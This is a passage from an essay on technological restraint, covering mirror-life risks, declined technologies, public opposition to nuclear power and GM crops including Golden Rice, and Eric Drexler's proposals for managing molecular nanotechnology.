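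In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should try. The group behind *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) included people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most of its members began as sceptics. Their argument has several steps:

1. Mirror bacteria could feed themselves outside the laboratory. *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too.
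2. Immune systems recognise germs largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that alert the immune system, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
3. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin or gut. Normally the body kills them, but mirror bacteria might multiply, and in many species besides humans.
4. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, so the bacteria might persist and spread in soil and water.
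5. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

Safeguards would not help for long. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but someone else could then remove that dependence fairly easily.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, does not accept the argument. In the Science Focus article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he said that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several existing antibiotics to work against mirror germs, and thinks drug-resistant natural germs are the greater danger. Scientists can test the immune response with mirror molecules alone, so they may be able to settle this part of the dispute without creating a mirror organism. Perrin's point about antibiotics is less reassuring,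 because antibiotics would not protect wild plants and animals.

If Adamala and colleagues are right, mirror life is the clearest case for Pandora's box pessimism, because nobody could recall the bacteria once released, the harm would far exceed the benefit, and evidence of harm would come too late. Prevention also looks feasible. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) put the cost of a concerted effort to make mirror bacteria at $500 million to $1 billion, more than a lone enthusiast could afford for now. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the cost and complexity could fall.

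It is harder to decide where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would forbid work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, as well as making a complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. The mirror ribosome falls between the two. It would be a mirror version of the cell's machine for building proteins, which consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA. Some scientists want one as a tool for making mirror drugs. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody build one. The biochemist Sebastian Oehm warns against drawing the line just before the final step, because then even a small violation would put the world at risk.

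So far the restraint is almost entirely voluntary. One of the 2025 appeals opposes creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose a severe risk, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026 a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still proposals. Sources differ on whether anyone is still trying to create mirror life. The Carnegie researchers knew of nobody who was, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. This may refer to past statements, since several former enthusiasts have changed their minds.

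Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before someone first creates mirror life. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect it, but detection would come too late to prevent its creation. Kalra's group therefore wants the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of doing so, and to share its research with China. Secret defensive work could look like a weapons programme and start a race to build mirror life.

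### Technologies that people declined to pursue

The record of technological restraint includes more than formal bans. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that people should consider not building dangerous AI, instead of only racing to build a safer version first. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or refused out of caution, including human genetic engineering and some medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s for a type of streptococcus that kills about half a million people a year.

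AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases that her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown it to be safe, which nobody can do without experiments. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but review boards had little reason to allow them, because a board takes the blame if a volunteer dies and gets no credit for the lives that a faster vaccine saves.

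Researchers' refusal to study a technology can end abruptly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has searched more widely and lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. Those in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include radiological "death dust", weather weapons and a hydrogen bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas thinks historians undercount restraint because unbuilt weapons leave little trace and people later assume they would never have worked. This is a good reason to look for more cases, but some of his are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol engines, when poor batteries explain much of it. In *No True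 Scotland*, Maas also objects to dismissing evidence from premodern societies. That evidence bears on whether all societies follow the same technological path, but is less relevant to whether a modern government can enforce a ban.

### Weak incentives and ready substitutes

Barnett and colleagues would reply that people give up a technology only when they do not badly want it or can easily replace it. Much of the record supports them. Adamala and colleagues themselves say that mirror bacteria offer little that chemists cannot get by other means. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up germ weapons, and the Soviet leaders still wanted germ weapons and cheated on the ban.

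AI Impacts concedes a related weakness in its own cases. Geoengineering and faster vaccines would have been very valuable to the world, but it is unclear how much of that value any one company or government could have captured, so each may have had little incentive to pursue them.

The ozone case fits the objection less well, because the substitutes were partly a result of the restrictions. The chemical company DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. Anyone judging the ban by the substitutes on sale in 1980 would have been too pessimistic. Recombinant DNA fits the objection worst of all. The scientists badly wanted to do the experiments, had nothing to replace them with and could have gained an advantage by cheating. They waited anyway, but only for seven months and with a promise of early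 review. The objection is therefore strong against permanent bans on something highly valuable, since none of these cases is a clear example of one succeeding, and weaker against short pauses.

### What the successful restraints share

The restraints that held had narrow targets. Berg's committee stopped two types of experiment and let the rest of molecular biology continue, and the Montreal negotiators listed particular chemicals. Most people in these fields could comply without giving up their careers or businesses.

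Potential cheats also depended on people who could punish them. Biologists needed grants, journals and the good opinion of colleagues, and chemical companies needed export markets. The Soviet army needed none of these for its germ weapons, and it could hide its work. When someone did cheat under the successful restraints, others found out early enough to respond, as with CFC-11 and He Jiankui's gene-edited twins.

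Maas adds that restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way. He thinks these conditions apply much less to AI. They partly apply to mirror life, since no one can sell an unfinished mirror bacterium, but companies can sell mirror molecules and get better at making them with each product.

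## Public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, 1970s to 2026

In 1974 biologists stopped their own experiments, whereas resistance to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops came from outside the laboratory, from neighbours, campaigners, voters and judges. Engineers and plant breeders already had working products when they met this resistance, so economists can estimate what people lost by refusing them. The estimates are large but disputed, because both technologies also faced other obstacles.

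### Nuclear power after the accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear evidence that it killed anyone. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

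American companies cancelled 67 planned reactors between 1979 and 1988, and after 1978 nobody in the United States began building a new one until 2013. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990. In 1978, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Austrians voted by a margin of one percentage point not to switch on a completed nuclear power station.

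Power companies often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million air pollution deaths worldwide since 1971, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. By that reasoning, each unbuilt reactor led to more deaths.

But protesters were not necessarily responsible. The American slowdown began before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Building costs were also rising fast. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. Safety rules explained only part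 of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors.

Cost has remained a problem even where politicians support nuclear power. Georgia's regulators firmly supported two new reactors at the Vogtle plant, which started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. South Korea brought its costs down by building similar designs repeatedly, so high costs are not inherent in the technology.

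Nobody can say how much of the slowdown in building new reactors was due to public fear and how much to cost, because accidents and protests also raised costs. They led to new rules, which forced companies to redesign half-built plants while paying interest on their loans. Existing reactors are a better test of the effect of public fear, since closing one does not recover the money spent on building it.

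### Germany's phase-out

Before 2011 Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. A centre-left government had negotiated a plan to close them by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government then allowed the newest to run into the 2030s. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested. Within months Merkel returned to the earlier timetable and permanently closed eight reactors. The last three shut in April 2023.

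Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effect of the closures up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity over the period and coal became cheaper, so simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would be misleading. They instead used machine learning on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much electricity each plant would produce in each hour with and without the closures. They took the difference between the two predictions as the effect of the phase-out.

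Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by local air pollution. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* gives the figures behind this estimate:

| Harm per year | Value assigned | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 extra deaths in Germany | $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
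| 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide | $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |

The rest was mainly the higher cost of generating or importing electricity. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version an economics journal published in 2022. Deaths still made up most of the total, but the earlier figure of 1,100 deaths a year may be too high. The campaign group WePlanet (2026), which supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths in all, which would average 1,600 a year over the 15 years since 2011.

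These totals depend on how economists value a death. Air pollution mostly kills people who are old or already ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths would reduce the cost. The estimate of 1,100 leaves out people in neighbouring countries, and counting them would raise the cost. Some critics suspect that Germany would have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, reports that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power even when the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

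The phase-out also reduced the risk of a nuclear disaster, but a rough calculation suggests that this benefit was worth about a tenth of the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year. If an accident would cost €300 billion, more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the ten reactors closed by 2017 would have needed a 1% chance of one every year for the benefit to match that cost. The world has had two accidents on that scale in about 20,000 reactor-years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year for ten reactors and a benefit of about €0.3 billion a year.

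### What changed opinion on nuclear power

Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Taking a version of the knowledge-deficit view, they suggest that people overestimate the danger of accidents and notice air pollution less, and they want the public to hear more about how pollution affects health.

Public opinion later shifted in favor of nuclear power. In April 2023, as Germany's last reactors closed, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the decision to close them was wrong. Russia had cut gas supplies the year before, and energy prices had soared. The timing suggests that this gave people a new reason to want the reactors' electricity, although polls alone can't prove it. In the United States, Gallup found that support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025.

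Policy has followed in several countries. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and that month President Trump ordered officials to aim to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum three months later supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

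Germany would find it hard to reverse its nuclear phase-out, because engineers are dismantling the reactors. Collingridge's test favors the option that is easiest to correct. By that test, keeping the plants running for a few more years would have been better, since the government could have closed them at any time.

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Opponents of GM crops have had most success in Europe, where shoppers could refuse GM food and still eat well. Golden Rice is a harder case because its inventors meant it for poor children. Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make them more likely to die of infections. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg produced rice with beta-carotene in the grain, which made it yellow, and they published the result in 2000.

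No country allowed farmers to grow it commercially until the Philippines did in July 2021. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what a decade of delay had cost India. Vitamin A deficiency there took about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually, through early death, blindness and illness. Under the pessimistic scenario of an earlier study, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them each year. The calculation then went as follows:

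1. Introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy years in total, with future years discounted at 3% annually.
2. Introducing it in 2012 would save only 4.14 million. The difference, about 1.4 million years, was the loss from waiting. Without discounting it was 2 million.
3. At $500 for each healthy year, and after subtracting about $20 million for publicity and breeding, introduction in 2002 was worth $2.76 billion.

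A government might still wait if it feared some hidden and irreversible harm. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that officials would take ten years on average to learn whether the fear was justified, with an even chance that it was not. The value of waiting was therefore

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02955) × $2.76 billion = $1.07 billion.

Here 0.5 is the chance that the fear proves groundless, 0.1 is the yearly rate at which the question is settled, and 0.02955 is the discount rate. Approving at once was worth more than this amount unless officials feared a cost of at least $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade. Wesseler and Zilberman treat that sum as a measure of the opposition's power. But they inferred it from the delay and did not observe what campaigners had made officials believe, so if something else caused the delay, the sum measures the effect of that instead.

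### Was the rice ready?

The calculation assumes that India could have planted Golden Rice in 2002. But the first versions contained little beta-carotene, and breeders had to transfer the trait into varieties that local farmers wanted. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) blamed the delay on continuing problems in producing strains that yielded as well as ordinary ones. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that the inserted DNA had interrupted one of the plant's own genes in a popular Indian variety, so the plants were stunted and yielded poorly.

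The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the rice had not been ready until 2007, the same method would give a loss of about 660,000 years of healthy life by 2012, less than half the published figure. If it was still not ready by 2012, opposition caused no such loss in India in that decade. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in poor countries, have questioned in The Conversation whether activists were to blame for the delay at all.

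Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to critics by repeating that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life. They have a point, because regulation also slows breeding by requiring a permit for each outdoor trial. In 2013, protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines. Opposition may therefore have caused some of the delay that looks technical, but nobody has worked out how much.

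There are also doubts about how much the rice would improve children's health. Wesseler and Zilberman relied partly on a 2012 trial in which Golden Rice supplied vitamin A to children as effectively as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal that published the trial later retracted the article because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper ethical approval and consent. The campaign site Food Revolution Network adds that the children were well fed, whereas those who most need the vitamin often eat too little fat to absorb it well. These points weaken the evidence but do not show that the rice fails. Only a trial among children who lack vitamin A could settle how well it works.

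### The Philippine approval and the court ruling

Farmers in the Philippines began growing Golden Rice in 2022. Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines*. Most of them work for the two institutes that developed the local variety, the state-run PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute. They calculate that a cup of cooked rice could supply 30–50% of the vitamin A that a young child needs. Average yields fell from 3.9 to 3.2 tonnes a hectare over three seasons, below the national average of about 4, although the researchers consider them comparable to those of popular varieties. By the end of 2023 the rice had reached 1,305 households. The eventual target is one million.

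In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit for Golden Rice. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, had asked for a writ of kalikasan, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The judges found a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and of an insect-resistant GM aubergine. Research cannot provide full certainty about any crop, including conventional ones.

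PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, a legal review, says the ruling was apparently suspended in May 2025. But the Manila Bulletin's later *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), which draws on a US government report from that December, says the ruling was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it. In May 2026, Zagado and colleagues were still waiting for the courts to clear the rice before expanding production.

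In April 2026, regulators granted a permit for a second GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, from the institutes that developed Golden Rice. Filipino farmers also grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, according to the Manila Bulletin. Farmers have a reason to demand the maize because it raises their incomes, while Golden Rice would mostly benefit children who do not know they lack vitamin A.

### Objections to ownership and control

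MASIPAG wants the government to suspend the new rice as well. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), MASIPAG officer Kenneth Cagula warns that corporate-owned GM crops will replace traditional seeds and trap small farmers in debt. The group also argues that a new crop will not fix the causes of malnutrition, which it identifies as poverty, high prices and low wages.

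Some of this can be disputed on factual grounds. Potrykus and Beyer assigned their patents to the agricultural company Syngenta in 2001 under a deal that required it to support their humanitarian project, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice, Part 1* explains. Farmers may save and replant the seed, which should cost no more than ordinary seed. Someone who learned this might worry less about debt. They could also understand the genetics correctly and still fear that one generous licence would make GM crops with stricter licences easier to accept, or prefer that the government spend the money on wages and varied diets.

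Ownership has also been a sticking point in Europe. The European Union allows farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain, and in 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same strict law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to loosen it for "new genomic techniques", which mostly means gene editing:

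- Plants with limited changes that could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding would escape most GM rules. Seed bags would carry a label, but food would not.
- Plants with more complex changes, and those engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides, would remain under the GM rules.
- Companies could still patent the plants but would have to list the patents in a public database.

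Patents were among the last issues the negotiators settled, because many farmers and small breeders feared that large companies would control the new seeds. The main rules would apply two years after the law takes effect, in 2028 at the earliest.

### Testing the knowledge-deficit view

In 1985 a Royal Society committee chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer published *The Public Understanding of Science*. The report argued that a better-informed public would make Britain more prosperous, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. It urged scientists to explain their work, and many institutions began promoting public understanding of science in the hope of winning support. Critics later called this hope the "deficit model", but it remains popular. In June 2026, for example, ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, held a session for Philippine journalists to "bridge the knowledge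 gap" (ISAAA, *Kapihan Session Convenes Media and Biotech Experts for a Dialogue*, 2026).

Researchers have tested the view in several ways:

| Study | People studied | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allum and colleagues, 2008 | 193 national surveys in 40 countries | Combined analysis of surveys | Knowledge and favourable attitudes to science go together weakly |
| Fernbach and colleagues, 2019 | 501 American adults in the main survey | Survey with a science quiz | The strongest opponents of GM food score lowest and rate their understanding highest |
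| McPhetres and colleagues, 2019 | 231 American students in the main experiment | Five weeks of lessons | Students who learned the science of GM food became more favourable to it |

Nick Allum and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.08 between general knowledge of science and general attitudes to it, which means knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. With a correlation that small, about 53% of people with above-average knowledge would have more favorable attitudes than average, compared with 47% of people with below-average knowledge. The correlation varied between technologies, so knowledge may matter more for some than for others.

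Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people how well they understood GM food, then quizzed them on science and genetics. Most respondents opposed GM food to some degree. The more strongly they opposed it, the lower they scored on the quiz and the better they thought they understood GM food. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. The findings suggest that educators would have difficulty reaching strong opponents, since people who believe they already understand a subject have little reason to attend a lesson on it.

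Neither set of surveys can show that ignorance causes opposition. People who dislike a technology may avoid reading about it, or distrust of scientists may cause both opposition and lower knowledge scores. An experiment can test whether ignorance is a cause, because the researchers decide who is taught about the technology.

Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for the knowledge-deficit view. Students who studied the science of GM food for five weeks became more willing to eat it and saw less risk in it. But they were not committed campaigners, and it would be hard to hold the public's attention for that long. In another experiment, run by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people with different values instead disagreed more about nanotechnology after receiving balanced information about it.

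Public ignorance was not the main obstacle to Golden Rice in the Philippines. Zagado and colleagues surveyed 694 households after giving them the rice, and 97% wanted to include it in their diet. The researchers had chosen provinces whose local governments were willing to take part, so support may be lower in the country as a whole. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a separate survey of 333 Filipino adults, which linked acceptance to reliable information and to confidence that shops would stock the rice. The survey can't show that information caused the acceptance, and most shops will have no Golden Rice to stock until the courts allow farmers to grow it.

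Supporters of GM crops have begun to teach judges as well. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event in autumn 2026 for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA ran it with CropLife Philippines, an industry association, and took the participants to a seed plant. Such lessons might help judges weigh evidence about safety, but the organisers are unlikely to reassure farmers who fear corporate control of seeds.

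## Eric Drexler's case against suppression, 1986 to 1991

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler considered whether to stop a technology that nobody had yet built, whereas people organised against nuclear power stations and GM crops only after they existed. In *Engines of Creation* he described molecular nanotechnology, in which machines called assemblers could make almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting molecules exactly where a design required.

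This ability to copy themselves would make assemblers cheap and dangerous. Drexler imagined one that contained a billion atoms and placed a million atoms a second, so it would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy. After ten hours of doubling there would be about 69 billion (2³⁶) assemblers. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first.

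Nobody has built an assembler, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that basic physics makes it impossible. Most of what laboratories now call nanotechnology is less ambitious. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that the term covers carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes, neither of which can build large objects to a programmed design.

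CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa has taken some early steps. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms two at a time on silicon cooled to about −269 °C. Their largest pattern contained 18 atoms. For a pattern of eight atoms, each of the four steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time, giving about a 70% chance of finishing without a mistake. Building a machine of a billion atoms would require a far lower error rate or a reliable way to correct errors. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had more success removing atoms, and one of their tools took silicon from the surface in all 163 attempts. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of this research, describes the progress as considerable but far short of an assembler.

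### The dangers

Drexler expected great benefits, including cheap goods and machines that repair human cells, but he also devoted a chapter to the dangers. The best known is runaway replication, in which artificial bacteria tougher than real ones could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this "gray goo".

He also expected AI systems that could do engineering a million times faster than people, and warned that such machines could displace human beings altogether. Even cruel states have needed their people as workers and soldiers, he argued, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI would need neither and might discard most of its population.

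### Seven options

Drexler then went through seven strategies, four for stopping the research and three for managing it.

Drexler thought that if individual researchers refused to do dangerous work, others would carry on. Berg's committee had persuaded a whole field to stop in 1974, though only for seven months.

Of the options on his list, Drexler objected most to campaigning for one country or alliance to ban the research. He argued that campaigners can win only where the public has power, so their success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He accepted that a country might sensibly give up nuclear weapons, because an enemy cannot occupy territory or rule people with bombs alone. But he thought a state with assemblers and AI could conquer even "a nation of Gandhis". He also thought such campaigns would waste activists' energy and alienate researchers who shared their fears.

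Drexler thought a worldwide ban by treaty was more promising but almost impossible, for two reasons. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can define what they are banning, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology and ordinary computing leads to AI through small steps that are each useful. Inspectors would also have little to look for, since replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. The first difficulty is real, and biologists now face it in deciding whether to allow a mirror ribosome. The second now applies less to AI because, although software is still easy to hide, companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

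A single power could instead suppress the research by force. It would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, then watch the whole world forever while holding back its own scientists. If it failed, someone would develop the technology in secret, and nobody would have been free to work on defences.

Drexler also rejected the opposite course, an all-out race by the democracies. They could not keep so large a project secret for years, and Soviet leaders who feared a decisive weapon might attack while they still could. He next considered a balance of power, which had kept some measure of peace for four decades, but only because a country could fall several years behind in technology and remain safe. With replicators or advanced AI, he thought, falling a single day behind could be fatal.

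Finally, the two blocs could develop the technology together. Drexler considered this more practical than it sounded. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and the language of mathematics, and the Americans and Soviets had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Even a ban would require each side's experts to work inside the other's laboratories to verify it. But cooperation would leave both sides facing each other with fearsome weapons and no protection. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

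None of the seven was enough on its own, so Drexler combined parts of several. The democracies would keep a lead large enough to work carefully, and would do so through open institutions that invited Soviet participation. Activists would press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular threats. The aim was to give the leading developers time to build a defence.

Drexler proposed steering the technology, although he accepted much of the argument that it was inevitable. He thought, like Barnett and colleagues four decades later, that nobody could stop it, but unlike them he saw reasons to slow parts of it down.

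### Buying time

The first assemblers would stay behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Designers would limit the number of times they could copy themselves and make them depend on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner had proposed much the same for bacteria. Such measures work against accidents, but a skilled enemy could design a replicator without them.

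Drexler therefore wanted to reduce the number of people with a reason to build their own assemblers. The public would get limited assemblers, which could make approved products such as houses, cars and computers but not weapons or unlimited copies of themselves. Researchers who needed more freedom would use sealed assembler laboratories. Each would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. A diamond shell and layers of sensors would surround the working space, and a charge would incinerate the contents if anyone broke in. Only information could leave, but after a public safety review, a limited assembler could manufacture what someone had invented inside.

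In 1991 Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit restated the plan in *Unbounding the Future*. They now considered runaway accidents easy to avoid. They compared a replicator that could live in the wild to a car that foraged for fuel in the forest, which would be much harder to build than an ordinary car and less useful. They also proposed that engineers never make a replicator that can run on an abundant natural compound. The book treats deliberate abuse as the main danger. By *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler had concluded that nobody needed tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient.

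The sealed laboratory partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because people could learn what a device does before it spreads. But they would learn only about its physical effects, not social ones such as millions of people losing their jobs. The laboratory also would not fully prevent abuse. Someone could design a deadly replicator inside, take the design out as information, and build it with a single unrestricted assembler. Drexler suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made, but expected others to work it out eventually. He wrote that preventing this indefinitely would take policing on a totalitarian scale.

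### Defending against a threat nobody has built

Permanent protection would come from active shields, automated defences that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Drexler wanted engineers to begin preparing early through what he called design-ahead, using computers to design devices they could not yet build. Once sealed laboratories existed, engineers and hobbyists would compete inside them, some inventing threats and others inventing shields. The best shields would then undergo trials in Earthlike environments in space.

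Drexler admitted that he could not describe the threats or the shields in detail. He argued by analogy that defence was possible, since cells survive viruses and societies survive criminals. They survive, he reasoned, because the two sides in each conflict are of a similar kind and the defender has local knowledge, stockpiles and allies.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because every living defender comes from a line that survived. Immune systems also improved over many generations in which infections killed large numbers of individuals. A species can survive such losses, but a replicator that consumed the biosphere would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. An attacker can also be unlike anything the defender has met before, as the warnings about mirror bacteria show.

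Drexler also conceded that dangerous replicators would be far easier to design than shields, and that people could build shields only after such replicators had become possible, leaving a period of danger in between. A shield would have to react quickly, because at the copying rate he assumed, an outbreak would grow about twelvefold every hour.

Drexler's plan for getting through this period relied on automated engineering. If AI systems worked a million times faster than people, a year of their work would equal a million years of human engineering, perhaps enough to find a shield against every physically possible threat. The defence against nanotechnology would then depend on powerful AI that people can trust, which he thought achievable "at least by human standards". Even with faster design, a trial to see whether a shield harms a forest over ten years would still take ten years. Such trials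 matter because a faulty shield could itself be a threat, as Bill Joy later objected.

Drexler's argument supports research into defences, since an imperfect shield would be better than none. But his case for allowing the technology to go ahead also depends on the shield being ready in time, which the argument does not show.

### Who would control the shield

Drexler assumed that some "leading force", probably controlled by a government or group of governments, would develop assemblers first. To simplify, he asked readers to pretend that "the good guys, attempting to be wise" could set its policy. He worried more about sloth and incompetence than about evil. He thought democratic governments were fairly tame, and that free speech, courts and a free press could restrain even a concentration of power greater than any in history.

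He also hoped to design the shield so that its owners could not control it. His example was a defence in space that would fire automatically, and only at massive flights of missiles, no matter who had launched them. No general could use it for an attack, and foreign inspectors could check the design. This is a good idea for missiles, which come in few kinds and are easy to recognise. But a shield against replicators would have to distinguish weapons from medical devices, and it would need updates as new threats appeared, so whoever wrote the updates would control it.

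A more serious problem is how Drexler expected the leading force to treat its rivals. He doubted that a shield could withstand an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers. He expected the leader to avoid one by using a temporary but overwhelming military advantage to stop anyone from catching up. The shield would then face only what attackers could gather in secret. Stopping rivals this way comes close to the suppression by force he had rejected, and is hard to reconcile with his promise to threaten no government's control over its own territory.

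Rivals would have to accept all this on trust. The Soviet Union had rejected the temporary American advantage in the Baruch Plan, and Drexler was asking it to tolerate a larger one. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that a race for assemblers would shorten warning times, alarm the countries that fell behind and probably end in war. He preferred arms control and collective security, though he admitted they would need unprecedented cooperation.

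Drexler's objection to national bans has held up better. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a government will sometimes exploit a ban that others obey. But the objection applies only when a technology offers a decisive advantage and a rival is close to having it. A national ban in 1986 would have caused none of the disasters he feared, because no country came close to building an assembler in the next four decades.

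### Four scenarios

*Unbounding the Future* also contains an early version of the idea that people's expectations help to decide how a technology arrives. In the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit imagined four ways in which the first assemblers might enter the world:

| Scenario | What people expect | How development proceeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical enthusiasm | Wealth, health and a clean environment | Everyone joins in without safeguards | A military group builds a replicator that kills everyone |
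| Suppression | Uncontrollable weapons | Open research stops; governments and extremists continue in secret | Disaster from an unexpected direction |
| Secret rivalry | National wealth, then military advantage | Japan, Europe and the United States hide their methods from one another | An arms race, with the ending left open |
| Open cooperation | Wealth that nobody has to take from anyone else | Democracies share research and keep key technology from dictators | Better health, more wealth and a recovering biosphere |

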